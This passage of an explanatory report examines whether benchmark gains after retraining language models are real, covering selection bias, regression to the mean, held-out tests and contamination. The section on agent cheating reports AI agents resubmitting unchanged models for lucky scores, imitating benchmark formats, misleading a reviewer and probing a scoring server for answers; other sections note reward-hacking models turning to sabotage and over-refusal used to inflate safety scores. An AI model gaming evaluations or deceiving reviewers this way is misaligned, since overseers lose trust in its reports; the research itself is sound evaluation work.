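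Hu and Tang had small models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. With 16 items in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. When GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing prompts, used 16 items to choose prompts for a set of banking queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points, but the gain on held-out questions was 1.2 points.

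Keeping only changes that look better biases the measured gains upward, even when there is just one candidate. A change that lowers true performance by one standard error will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. In the runs where Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so such loops have many harmful changes to accept by mistake.

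Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ranked 173 entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling the result to the full 500 tasks, they estimated that the two leading entries' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The adjustment corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for leaked solutions or faulty tests.

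This is regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this variant of Goodhart's law may be the easiest to correct, using Bayesian statistics. Here, the correction shrinks the winning version's lead according to how much the versions are likely to differ, so if they don't differ at all, the whole 5.3-point lead disappears.

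*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between which candidate scored best on the available items and how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing would do on new data. A company that plans to retrain every month needs to know how well the procedure would do, which the best candidate's score doesn't measure.

### Retesting the failures

A model tends to pass some of its earlier failures on a second test even if nobody retrains it. The invented team has held back 85 of M2's failures. Suppose that M2 passes 40 of them half the time and always fails the other 45. If the team runs the unchanged M2 again, they should expect about 20 passes, give or take 6. Since M2 originally scored zero on these items, it would seem to have closed 24% of its headroom. A retrained model that passes 30 of the 85 has therefore gained only about 10 passes over the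 unchanged M2.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. M2 failed the borderline cases by chance, so it should pass some of them on a second run. There should also be similar cases that M2 passed by chance, and some of those will fail on a second run, so the score on the whole benchmark should stay about the same. The bias appears when the team looks only at the failures.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B, unchanged, twice on 200 mathematics problems with random sampling switched off. On the second run, the model seemed to have learned 6 problems and lost the ability to solve 9 others. Much of this difference came from the way the server processed requests in batches. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%.

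Very hard problems can be even more misleading. In another comparison, the unchanged model had failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. When Xu and colleagues gave it another 128 attempts at each, it solved 7 of the problems, each exactly once. A researcher who had trained the model between the two rounds might have announced that it could now solve problems it couldn't solve before. The invented team can avoid this mistake by running the unchanged M2 on the held-back failures several times and comparing the retrained model with those results.

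### When a narrow gain is enough

A narrow gain can still be useful. If a company uses a model only to read invoices in one fixed layout and tests it on a random sample of recent ones, a gain specific to that layout is exactly what the company needs, though the model may still be bad at reading receipts. Even memorized answers can help at a help desk where many customers ask the same question in the same words.

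Wahi distinguishes memorization from legitimate specialization. A rule is acceptable if it would still be correct after someone replaced every case in the test. For example, a contract reviewer may follow an official limit on how long a contract can run, because the limit exists whether or not anyone tests for it. If an optimizer inferred the same number from three failed cases, the rule would lack that support, even if it were worded identically. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out where the rule came from.

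One of Wahi's loops seems to have produced the useful kind of specialized gain. It rewrote a prompt using 81 of 100 cases and kept the other 19 hidden. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the 19. Wahi considers this the only result in the project that supports a claim of generalization. It is encouraging, but the 10.5-point gain is just two more passes, and repeating the test without any changes could move the number of passes by one.

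The help desk and the invoice company know roughly what their users will send, but the invented team's assistant is open to any question. A gain limited to the benchmark's format would therefore help only the users whose messages resemble the test. That gain could still justify releasing the retrained model if nothing else got worse, but the team couldn't claim that the assistant corrects false claims more often in general.

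## Experiments on training against benchmarks

Several groups have trained models to do well on one set of tests and then measured them on others. Their results give the invented team some idea of when a gain is likely to carry over. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the fullest experiment, in which AI agents devise training methods to raise a model's safety scores.

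The experiments covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model, chosen because it had plenty of room to improve. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program tested the result and posted the score on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

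The agents knew which benchmarks counted and how the untrained model scored on each, but they never saw a test item. They were also not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.

Scores rose for all ten behaviours, though by very different amounts:

| Behaviour | Headroom closed by the best method | What the held-out benchmark contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
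| Deception | 82% | New situations that give a reason to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Tasks that use tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a data protection law left out of the main tests |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen text-adventure games |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
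| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Conversations built on a false premise |

### The headroom score and the geometric mean

Each percentage in the middle column combines three to five benchmarks. For a single benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate the percentage as (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), as in the earlier example of OpenAI's mental health set. The baseline is the untrained model's score. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is 20% of the headroom, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is 50%. A negative value means training lowered the score.

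Dividing by the headroom also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. The benchmarks in the study have about 200 test examples on average. At that size, the standard error of one score is 3.5 points (7% of the headroom) with a baseline of 0.5, and 2.1 points (21% of the headroom) with a baseline of 0.9. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks with a baseline below 0.9, which limits the problem.

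The overall score is then the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of their values. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. This is meant to stop a method from winning through a large gain on one benchmark while ignoring the others.

Suppose the invented team treats its three groups of failures as separate benchmarks. Retraining fixes 80% of the failures in the first two groups and none of the 40 with pasted documents, and the model loses no passes. The ordinary average of the three fix rates is 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0. If the model also fixes two of those 40 failures, the average rises only to 0.55, while the geometric mean rises to (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.32. The geometric mean can therefore expose a neglected group, but two lucky passes can hide it. A team that uses this score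 should also publish the rate for each group.

### Instruction-following fell in every run

Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every trained model on 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (which covers 57 academic subjects), 200 problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval (which contains instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit). They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's.

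Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a lenient test. For a model that follows the instructions in 70% of the IFEval prompts, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the score has to drop by roughly 13 points before the intervals separate. An ordinary test of the difference between two independent scores would detect a drop of about 9 points, and a paired comparison would usually detect even smaller drops.

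The difference matters because the reported method's IFEval score fell in all ten runs, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, including those on deception and jailbreaks. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run. All these methods passed the check. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Their abstract makes the much stronger claim that the methods preserve general capability.

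The deception run shows that the problem is hard to avoid even when anticipated. The agent reasoned that a model trained to ignore pressure added to a question might learn to ignore any addition, including a harmless instruction about format. Its winning method therefore used matched pairs much like the ones the invented team needs. The two texts in each pair were identical except for one claim, which was true in one and false in the other, such as the wrong capital for a country. The model learned to correct the false claim and carry on normally from the true one. Other examples rewarded it for following format instructions. The method closed 82% of the headroom, but the IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points.

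### Held-out benchmarks and audits

For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. It had to test the same underlying fault with different material. For example, they distinguish lying under pressure from lying because a user told the model to. Fixing one may not fix the other, so the hidden deception benchmark also tested lying under pressure.

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. This is the study's best evidence that the gains did not come only from fitting to the test, but it is weaker for power seeking and privacy. The held-out material for those two came from benchmarks that the agents were already trying to improve on, with different games for power seeking and a different law for privacy. Spiesberger and colleagues showed with detective puzzles that a gain can carry over to unseen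 parts of a benchmark without carrying over to a related benchmark.

For their remaining tests, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods for each behaviour had the highest held-out score. This turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, as they plainly state, but it doesn't affect the ten comparisons above. They also applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large and reported the results on the same held-out benchmarks. The gains persisted, but the researchers had chosen these methods partly because they did well on those benchmarks. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

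The most independent test was Petri, an auditing tool that nobody had used to choose a method in these runs. One model invents a scenario and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

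To see how closely the audit followed the benchmark score, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two behaviours:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

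Most of the improvement came between the worst and middle-ranked methods. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method gained 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top-ranked method. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and the worst method made the model more deceptive than before training, even though the model's benchmark score rose slightly.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard may already get all the gains that training on the benchmarks can provide, the small models may have reached the limit of what they can learn in half an hour, or the gains may be continuing too slowly to detect with four methods. Luck could also explain the result, since the winner has the best of about 150 noisy scores. Auditing more methods near the top would help to settle this.

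In two comparisons by Chen and colleagues, the benchmark score would not have led a developer to the method that did better in the audit, which is another reason to distrust small leads. They repeated two runs but let the agents train only methods that a judge considered unusual. For power seeking, the unusual and ordinary methods both closed 41% of the headroom, but the unusual one did much better in the audit. For sycophancy, the unusual method closed 34% of the headroom and the ordinary one closed 23%, but the unusual one did worse in the audit, hardly better than the untrained model.

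### One benchmark or several

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. They conclude that the method's improvement was specific to one test.

Their chart of the same run complicates this conclusion. According to its labels, the method also closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. The text omits this result. So a method developed on one benchmark would have easily passed the main study's held-out test, despite making no progress on two other benchmarks for the same fault. Passing one held-out benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, including for the ten successes in the main study.

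The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark of harmful requests, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. Half of the agents on each team found a method that closed at least 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench or 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had not used. For all three methods, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

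Results again varied across benchmarks in ways the averages don't show. Each winner improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two. A team that had held out only the benchmark with the improvement would have concluded that the method transferred. If the invented team has the resources, two or three held-out sets by different writers would be much better than one.

The jailbreak comparison is a fairly clean test of breadth. The single-benchmark teams used the same small model as the main jailbreak run, and each scored about 150 methods, roughly as many as the main run. But they had eight agents where the main run had five, and each benchmark had only one team. Using several benchmarks also increases the total number of test items, which makes it harder for a method to come out on top by luck. A fairer comparison would match several benchmarks with a single one that has as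 many items in total, but Chen and colleagues didn't try this.

### Refusing more to look safer

The single-benchmark runs also show how much a model can raise its safety score simply by refusing more. Chen and colleagues checked whether the trained models still complied with harmless requests and rejected methods that made them refuse too many. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted ones, so a team that looked only at benchmark scores would have chosen the rejected methods. One of them left a model complying with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum for acceptance was 58%.

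The same thing happened when the agents worked on ten behaviours at once. In these runs, twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The score now came from 548 Petri conversations. A plain geometric mean would have been zero whenever one of the ten behaviours failed to improve, so Chen and colleagues used

score = (number of behaviours improved / 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on those behaviours.

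A method that closed half the headroom on four behaviours and improved nothing else would score 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Methods were also rejected if they made the model incoherent, increased its evaluation awareness, made any behaviour significantly worse, or raised over-refusal.

On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0% but failed the over-refusal check. A judge had rated every conversation from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (refusing an entirely harmless request), and the rejected method averaged 1.87, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model. An average of 1.87 would result if almost one conversation in ten scored 10 and the rest scored 1.

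The main conflict was between overall safety and willingness to help. Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on GLM-4-32B and contributed to 84 of the 90 on Qwen2.5-72B. Improving one of the ten behaviours rarely made another much worse.

Both accepted winners had slightly higher over-refusal ratings than the untrained models and passed because the difference was within the margin of error. On Qwen2.5-72B, the winner cleared the limit by 0.001. When agents submit hundreds of methods, some that increase refusals will pass by luck, so a developer should measure the winner's over-refusal again on new harmless requests.

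These runs had no independent test comparable to the held-out benchmarks. The agents were trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the improvement in Petri ratings isn't evidence of transfer.

### Cheating by the agents

After each run, Chen and colleagues had one model scan the agents' records, including their reasoning, for cheating. Another model read the suspicious records in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases fell into more than one category.

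Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became the reported method. The 2.4% is best taken as a minimum, because the researchers don't say how many cases their monitor would miss.

One agent planned to train the model on examples that followed the instruction categories in IFEval, a capability check, and to tell the reviewer that the examples were generic. If this had worked, the model might have kept its IFEval score while getting worse at following other kinds of instruction. Tests for side effects therefore need as much protection as tests that measure the improvement.

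An agent that can request scores can exploit a benchmark even when the test items are hidden. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents submitted predictions to a server and received a score for the whole set. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that one agent worked out the correct answers by varying its predictions and watching how the score changed. If changing a single prediction raises the score, for example, the new answer must be right. The agents in the August study submitted whole models and could not change one answer at a time, which makes this method far more difficult. They could still learn from 150 rounds of scores which kinds of training suited the test.

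### A gain that disappeared on a production model

That earlier study, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, posed a different problem. A small model labelled pairs of chat replies according to which was better, and made many mistakes. The task was to train a stronger model on these labels so that it judged as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The researchers measured success with

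performance gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

This has the same form as headroom closed, but the upper limit is a score a real model has achieved, not a perfect score.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. When the team applied the two best methods to other tasks, the best one recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to its reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there. Even the successful results depended partly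 on adjusting the methods' settings for each new task.

The team then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, and the press repeated the claim, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the best. In the original experiment it recovered 78% of the gap, while the winning method recovered 97%. The trial shows that one good method failed to transfer, and the winner might have done better or worse. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't elicit the production model's preferences properly, because they only asked it to choose between A and B with a single token. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

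The August study contains a more encouraging attempt at production scale. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

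This comparison favours the agent because it chose its data for their effect on that Petri audit, whereas Anthropic's production training presumably had wider aims. The result makes it plausible that a small, well-chosen dataset can substantially improve a large model, but showing how much would require an audit that the agent had not been trying to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of their gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a deployed model would often go through.

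### When the test looks like the training

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the models behave well in chat-style tests, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

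A developer who had tested those models only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues later improved behaviour by adding tool descriptions to existing training chats, which suggests that part of the remedy may take little effort.

A test can also be too similar to the training to reveal which of two methods is better. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to respond to a manipulated prompt as it would to the plain version. Both methods used a fixed set of prompts. In one, the model learned from responses generated before training began. In the other, it generated new responses throughout training, and an unchanged copy of the model scored them as responses to the plain prompt.

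Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks in a fixed set of unseen jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for successful attacks. This adaptive test revealed more remaining weaknesses in some of the models trained on ready-made responses. The models that had generated their own responses during training resisted these attacks better and lost less of their general ability.

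This is one of the better-controlled comparisons because both methods started from the same models and prompts. Han and colleagues tested three model families on each of three problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks and failure to mention a relevant danger. For failure to mention a danger, the training and test prompts came from different areas of safety, and the second method did better than the first in two of the three families and about as well in the other. They did not compare the second method with ordinary reinforcement learning from human preferences.

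For the invented team, this means two retrained versions with the same score on edition B may behave very differently when a user argues back. Someone should try to talk each version out of its corrections, changing tactics in response to its replies.

### Training on examples that fool a model

Before chatbots, researchers also asked people to write questions that a model would get wrong, then trained the next model on those questions. They hoped that harder examples would make models rely less on superficial patterns.

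In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write either questions that fooled a model or ordinary questions. Models trained on the questions that fooled a model usually did better on other tests made of trick questions, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers can't easily explain the result.

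This is a warning for any team that trains only on failed cases, because those cases over-represent what the old model found difficult, and users also send many ordinary messages. It is another reason to mix in cases that M2 already handles well.

More rounds may improve the outcome. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked writers to produce examples that would fool a model, and updated the model over 20 rounds of collection. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. The resulting models made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on ordinary examples. However, the writers worked with only a small set of passages, so they could cover the possible errors far more thoroughly than anyone could for an assistant that handles any topic.

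### Which features of training mattered

The winning methods in the August study had a lot in common, but this doesn't show what made them work. Of all the methods the agents proposed, 74% trained the model partly on its own answers, 63% included something to preserve its old abilities, and 55% used matched pairs. Agents copied successful ideas from one another, so a useless feature could have spread along with a useful one. Methods with larger training sets did not generally score higher, but the methods also differed in other ways.

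For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues did vary the ingredients deliberately. They repeated the run with restrictions on what the agents could do:

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on unchanged public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
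| No restriction | 26.4% |

Letting the agents write new data made no visible difference when they had to use plain supervised fine-tuning. The third row adds a KL divergence term, which can train the model to answer a leading question the way its frozen copy answers a neutral one. Adding this term quadrupled the result.

The separate benchmark scores explain much of this pattern. With plain fine-tuning, the best methods closed about 40% of the headroom on a test of whether a model's feedback changes to please the user, but less than 2% on a test based on people's accounts of their personal conflicts. A team that ran only the first test would have considered plain fine-tuning a success. The unrestricted agents closed 68% of the headroom on the first test and 33% on the second.

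Each row in the table comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues found differences of 6 to 9 points when they removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as the shared forum, but they say repeats of the same setup varied by more than that. The 14-point gap in the table is larger, but one repeat of each row might shrink it considerably. They also didn't run the held-out benchmark or Petri on these models. The results show which kind of training could raise several benchmark scores at once, but not whether the improvement carried over to anything else.

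Of the features associated with transfer, broad training material has the most support. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark runs, Anthropic's chat-trained models and Kutasov and colleagues' near-copies of a blackmail test all support this association, across different models and kinds of misconduct. But none of these experiments changed breadth alone. Several benchmarks contain more items than one benchmark does, varied safety training may also be better written, and Kutasov and colleagues used different methods to produce the replies in their two datasets.

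The evidence for training on responses the model generates as it learns is narrower but better controlled. Han and colleagues kept the models and prompts the same, and Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting for the related reason that the trained model stayed closer to the old one. The randomized trial by Kaushik and colleagues is the best controlled and counts against training only on failures, but it used much older models and questions with short, definite answers. None of these studies randomly assigned a deployed assistant's failures to different kinds of training and compared the results on fresh cases. The invented team could do this on a small scale with its 170 failures, but it would need far more than 85 held-back items to detect any but a large difference.

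## Testing whether an improvement is real

The invented team calls the snapshot from its trial run M3. M3 passes all 85 failures it was trained on and 26 of the 85 held back. If it also passes the 780 items that M2 passed, it scores (780 + 85 + 26) / 950, or 93.8%, on the sound items of edition B, up 11.7 points from M2's 82.1%.

The team cannot tell from its training measurements how much of this gain is real. As Bajaj points out, fine-tuning on test items lowers the training loss and raises benchmark accuracy just as real learning does. The team therefore has to test M3 on material that is less and less like the training cases and see how much of the gain remains.

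### Held-back failures

Most of M3's apparent gain on the held-back items, 31% of the headroom, is regression to the mean, because the unchanged M2 passes 20 of them when the team runs it again. That leaves only about 6 passes to credit to the training. If M3's verdicts vary from run to run as much as M2's do, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about 4.5, so a gap of 6 could easily be luck. Running each snapshot ten times would cut the standard error to 1.4 and take only 1,700 short replies.

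M3's results on the held-back items differ much more from its results on the 85 training items, all of which it passes. Forty of the held-back items are pasted documents, a kind that M3 never trained on, so the fair comparison is with the other 45. Even if all 26 held-back passes were among those 45, M3 would still fail 19 of them. Much of the gain must therefore be specific to the training items.

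If M3 had done as well on the held-back items as on the others, the team could have ruled out that it had only memorized individual answers, but not that it had learned the habits of edition B's writers, who wrote both halves. *BAITBENCH* cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan in which one of the most common kinds of leak was drawing training and test samples from the same source. The held-back failures also can't show whether retraining damaged anything M2 could do, since M2 had already failed all of them.

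### A fresh parallel set

For the next test, writers who have never seen edition B's items write a new parallel set of 1,000 messages. The team checks the messages for faults, and then both snapshots answer them. M3 passes 60 items that M2 fails and fails 45 that M2 passes, a net gain of 15 items, or 1.5 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of √(105 − 15²/1000) / 1000, or 1.0 point, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 points.

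M3 can't have seen these items in training, but they follow edition B's specification, so a model that had learned to handle edition B's style would do well on them too. The set is also rather small. With this many changed verdicts, the team would need about 3,700 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points.

In 2024, researchers suspected that many models had trained on the test problems in GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a well-known fresh parallel set of problems in the same style. People wrote all of the problems without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419. An audit and some trimming to match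 the size of GSM8K's answers reduced it to 1,205.

The researchers compared each model's score on the old set with its score on the new one, so if the new set had been harder, the drop in scores could have been mistaken for evidence of memorization. They checked for this more carefully than most researchers do. When annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would have given 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

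The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorized it, though the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even the overfitted models could do some arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems.

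The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have kept the test out of just one model's training data. So a model that does equally well on fresh items may still have trained on the old ones.

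### The transfer ratio

The team can summarize the two results with a transfer ratio, the gain on fresh items divided by the gain on the benchmark:

transfer ratio = 1.5 / 11.7 = 13%.

About an eighth of M3's gain on edition B appears on new items of the same kind. The corresponding figure was 6% for the prompt optimizer that Hu and Tang tested on banking queries, and 95% for Wahi's prompt rewrite with 19 hidden cases, although the 95% was based on two extra passes.

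The invented team's ratio is also very uncertain. Dividing the ends of the interval for fresh items by 11.7 gives a range from −4% to 30%, even if we treat 11.7 as exact.

The team's calculation isn't exact, because it assumes that M3 still passes every item M2 passed. On a second run, the unchanged M2 should pass about 40 of the 170 items it failed and fail about as many that it passed before. If M3 also fails 40 items that M2 passed, it scores 89.6% on edition B, the gain is 7.5 points and the ratio is 20%. The team should run M3 on all 950 items before it calculates anything.

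Ratios like this become meaningless when the benchmark gain is small, since dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any result. Training can still be worthwhile when the ratio is low. If a model gained 40 points on the benchmark and 8 on fresh items, the ratio would be only 20%, but its users would be much better off. The team should report both gains next to the ratio.

### Newly broken cases

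The net gain of 15 items comes from 105 changed verdicts, of which 60 were gains and 45 were losses. If M3 had gained 15 items and lost none, its score would have risen by the same 1.5 points, but the standard error would have been only 0.4 points, and the improvement would almost certainly have been real. The losses also matter in themselves, because each one represents users whose mistakes M2 would have caught. Someone has to read all 105 changed verdicts, because M3 is arguably the worse assistant if most of the gains concern the locations of famous buildings and some of the losses concern doses of medicine.

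However, many of the 45 losses may not be real. A second run of M2 on edition B would change about 40 verdicts in each direction, so a second run on the fresh set would probably change a similar number. To filter out these chance changes, the team can run both snapshots five times and count an item as newly broken only if M2 passes it at least four times and M3 at most once. An item that each snapshot passes half the time has about a 3.5% chance of meeting this rule. The same rule in reverse would reduce the count of 60 gains.

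Retraining can also worsen behaviour outside the benchmark, even when every training example shows good behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned appropriate behaviour in one domain and carried it into another where it was inappropriate. On a privacy test, adding general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples left the rate of misbehaviour high, but adding 50 good examples from the test itself lowered the rate on the remaining items to that of the starting model.

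It is encouraging that the repair took only 50 examples, but it works only for damage the developer already knows about. The 50 examples and the remaining items came from a random split of one test, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of privacy questions. The invented team should look for new failures in tasks that aren't about false claims, such as summarizing a document that the user knows to be wrong.

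### A different benchmark

A second benchmark for the same standard, written by people who have never seen edition B, tests whether M3 has learned more than the first benchmark's specification. If M3 improves on both benchmarks, the habits of one group of writers can't explain the improvement. But both groups may have left out the same things, such as claims in other languages.

If the model does not improve on the second benchmark, the result is harder to interpret, because that benchmark may measure something slightly different. The single-benchmark experiments on prompt injection showed that a method can do well on one unseen benchmark and make no progress on two others, so a single outside test is not enough to confirm or rule out a real improvement.

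*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, July 2025) shows that a model's scores can differ drastically between benchmarks. The researchers deliberately trained small models on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a suite of ten tests. All the models had fewer than 250 million parameters, far too few to score competitively without training on the test data. In one version of the experiment, they trained a model on nine of the test sets and then tested it on all ten.

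| Test | Best model on the leaderboard | Small model trained on nine test sets |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (in training) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| LegalBench (in training) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K (in training) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The high scores show that a model can top a leaderboard through memorization alone. OpenBookQA offers four answers to each question, so a model that picked at random would score about 25%. The small models scored zero, so they were probably not answering in the required form, and their score doesn't measure what they knew.

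Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they built a worst case and that larger models may behave differently. M3 would, because it was already a capable assistant before its retraining. It would get a respectable score on a second benchmark even if it had memorized every reply in its training set. The invented team can learn almost nothing about the retraining from M3's score alone, so it has to compare that score with M2's on the same benchmark.

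### A changed format

The team can also test the same claims in different formats. It might take 200 new false claims and write each one twice, first as a short message in edition B's style and then as a remark in the tenth message of a long conversation. If M3 gains 10 points on the short messages and 2 on the long conversations, most of what it learned depends on the format. If it gains about as much on both, the improvement carries over to long conversations, though it may not carry over to other formats.

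*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much a change of test format can reveal when comparing older and newer models. Models from after November 2023 did much better on MMLU than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation, but no better on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Those two tests don't show the model a list of answers. The evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

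The researchers rewrote both tests as multiple-choice questions with the options listed, without changing the knowledge needed. The newer models then took a lead about as large as on MMLU. The researchers conclude that the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions, and that memorized MMLU questions were not the main reason for their lead.

### The opposite error

All the tests so far reward M3 for objecting. As with over-refusal, the team also has to test for the opposite error, by checking whether M3 objects to messages in which the user is right.

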